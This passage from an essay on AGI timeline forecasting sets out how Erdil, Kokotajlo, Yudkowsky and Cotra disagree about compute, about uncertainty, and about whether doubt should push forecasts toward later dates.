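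In 2023, Erdil's doubts about the compute framework made his dates later. Kokotajlo thinks extra compute matters less for research than Erdil does, and this makes Kokotajlo's dates earlier.

Anthropic accelerated without faster growth in its training compute, which slightly favours Kokotajlo's view. But Anthropic was buying more compute throughout, so this doesn't test progress on a fixed stock of chips.

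### Why doubt doesn't favour a late date

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that doubt alone should push Yudkowsky's dates later. Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, so he puts more probability than Cotra does on each year before then. Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky is the more confident of the two and should move towards Cotra's forecast to the extent that he might be wrong.

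Yudkowsky answers by asking about someone whose median forecast for AGI is 50,000 years away. That forecast is spread far more widely than Cotra's, so by Humbali's reasoning this person should count as even humbler than Cotra. But the forecast implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali admits would be overconfident.

There is no neutral way to spread probability over dates. Suppose you know only that AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. If every year is equally likely, the median is about 50 years away. If AGI is as likely to arrive in 1 to 10 years as in 10 to 100, the median is 10 years away. Erdil made the same point in 2023, saying that "entropy is relative" and that a forecaster has to choose a typical timescale first. He chose a long one because he thought it suited a technology that seemed possible but nobody had a concrete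 plan to build. Other people can dispute that reason, which they couldn't do if he had appealed only to his uncertainty.

Doubt tends to favour later dates when the forecast date is very near. Cotra noted that when asking whether AI will take more or less than four years, almost any uncertainty is a reason to expect more, because AI has so little time in which to arrive early. This applies to today's forecasts of 2027, but a forecast of 2050 made in 2020 could be wrong by decades in either direction.

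Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much time to add to the forecast. Erdil would multiply the expected wait, because projects so often take longer than planned. Kokotajlo would add about three years. He thinks projects overrun when people plan them by imagining a series of steps, and that such overruns are no reason to assume a steady trend will suddenly slow to half speed.

Someone who stops trusting Bio Anchors should stop using 2050 as a starting point. To replace it with a later date, they would need a reason to expect delay, such as evidence that an idea is missing or that data will run short.
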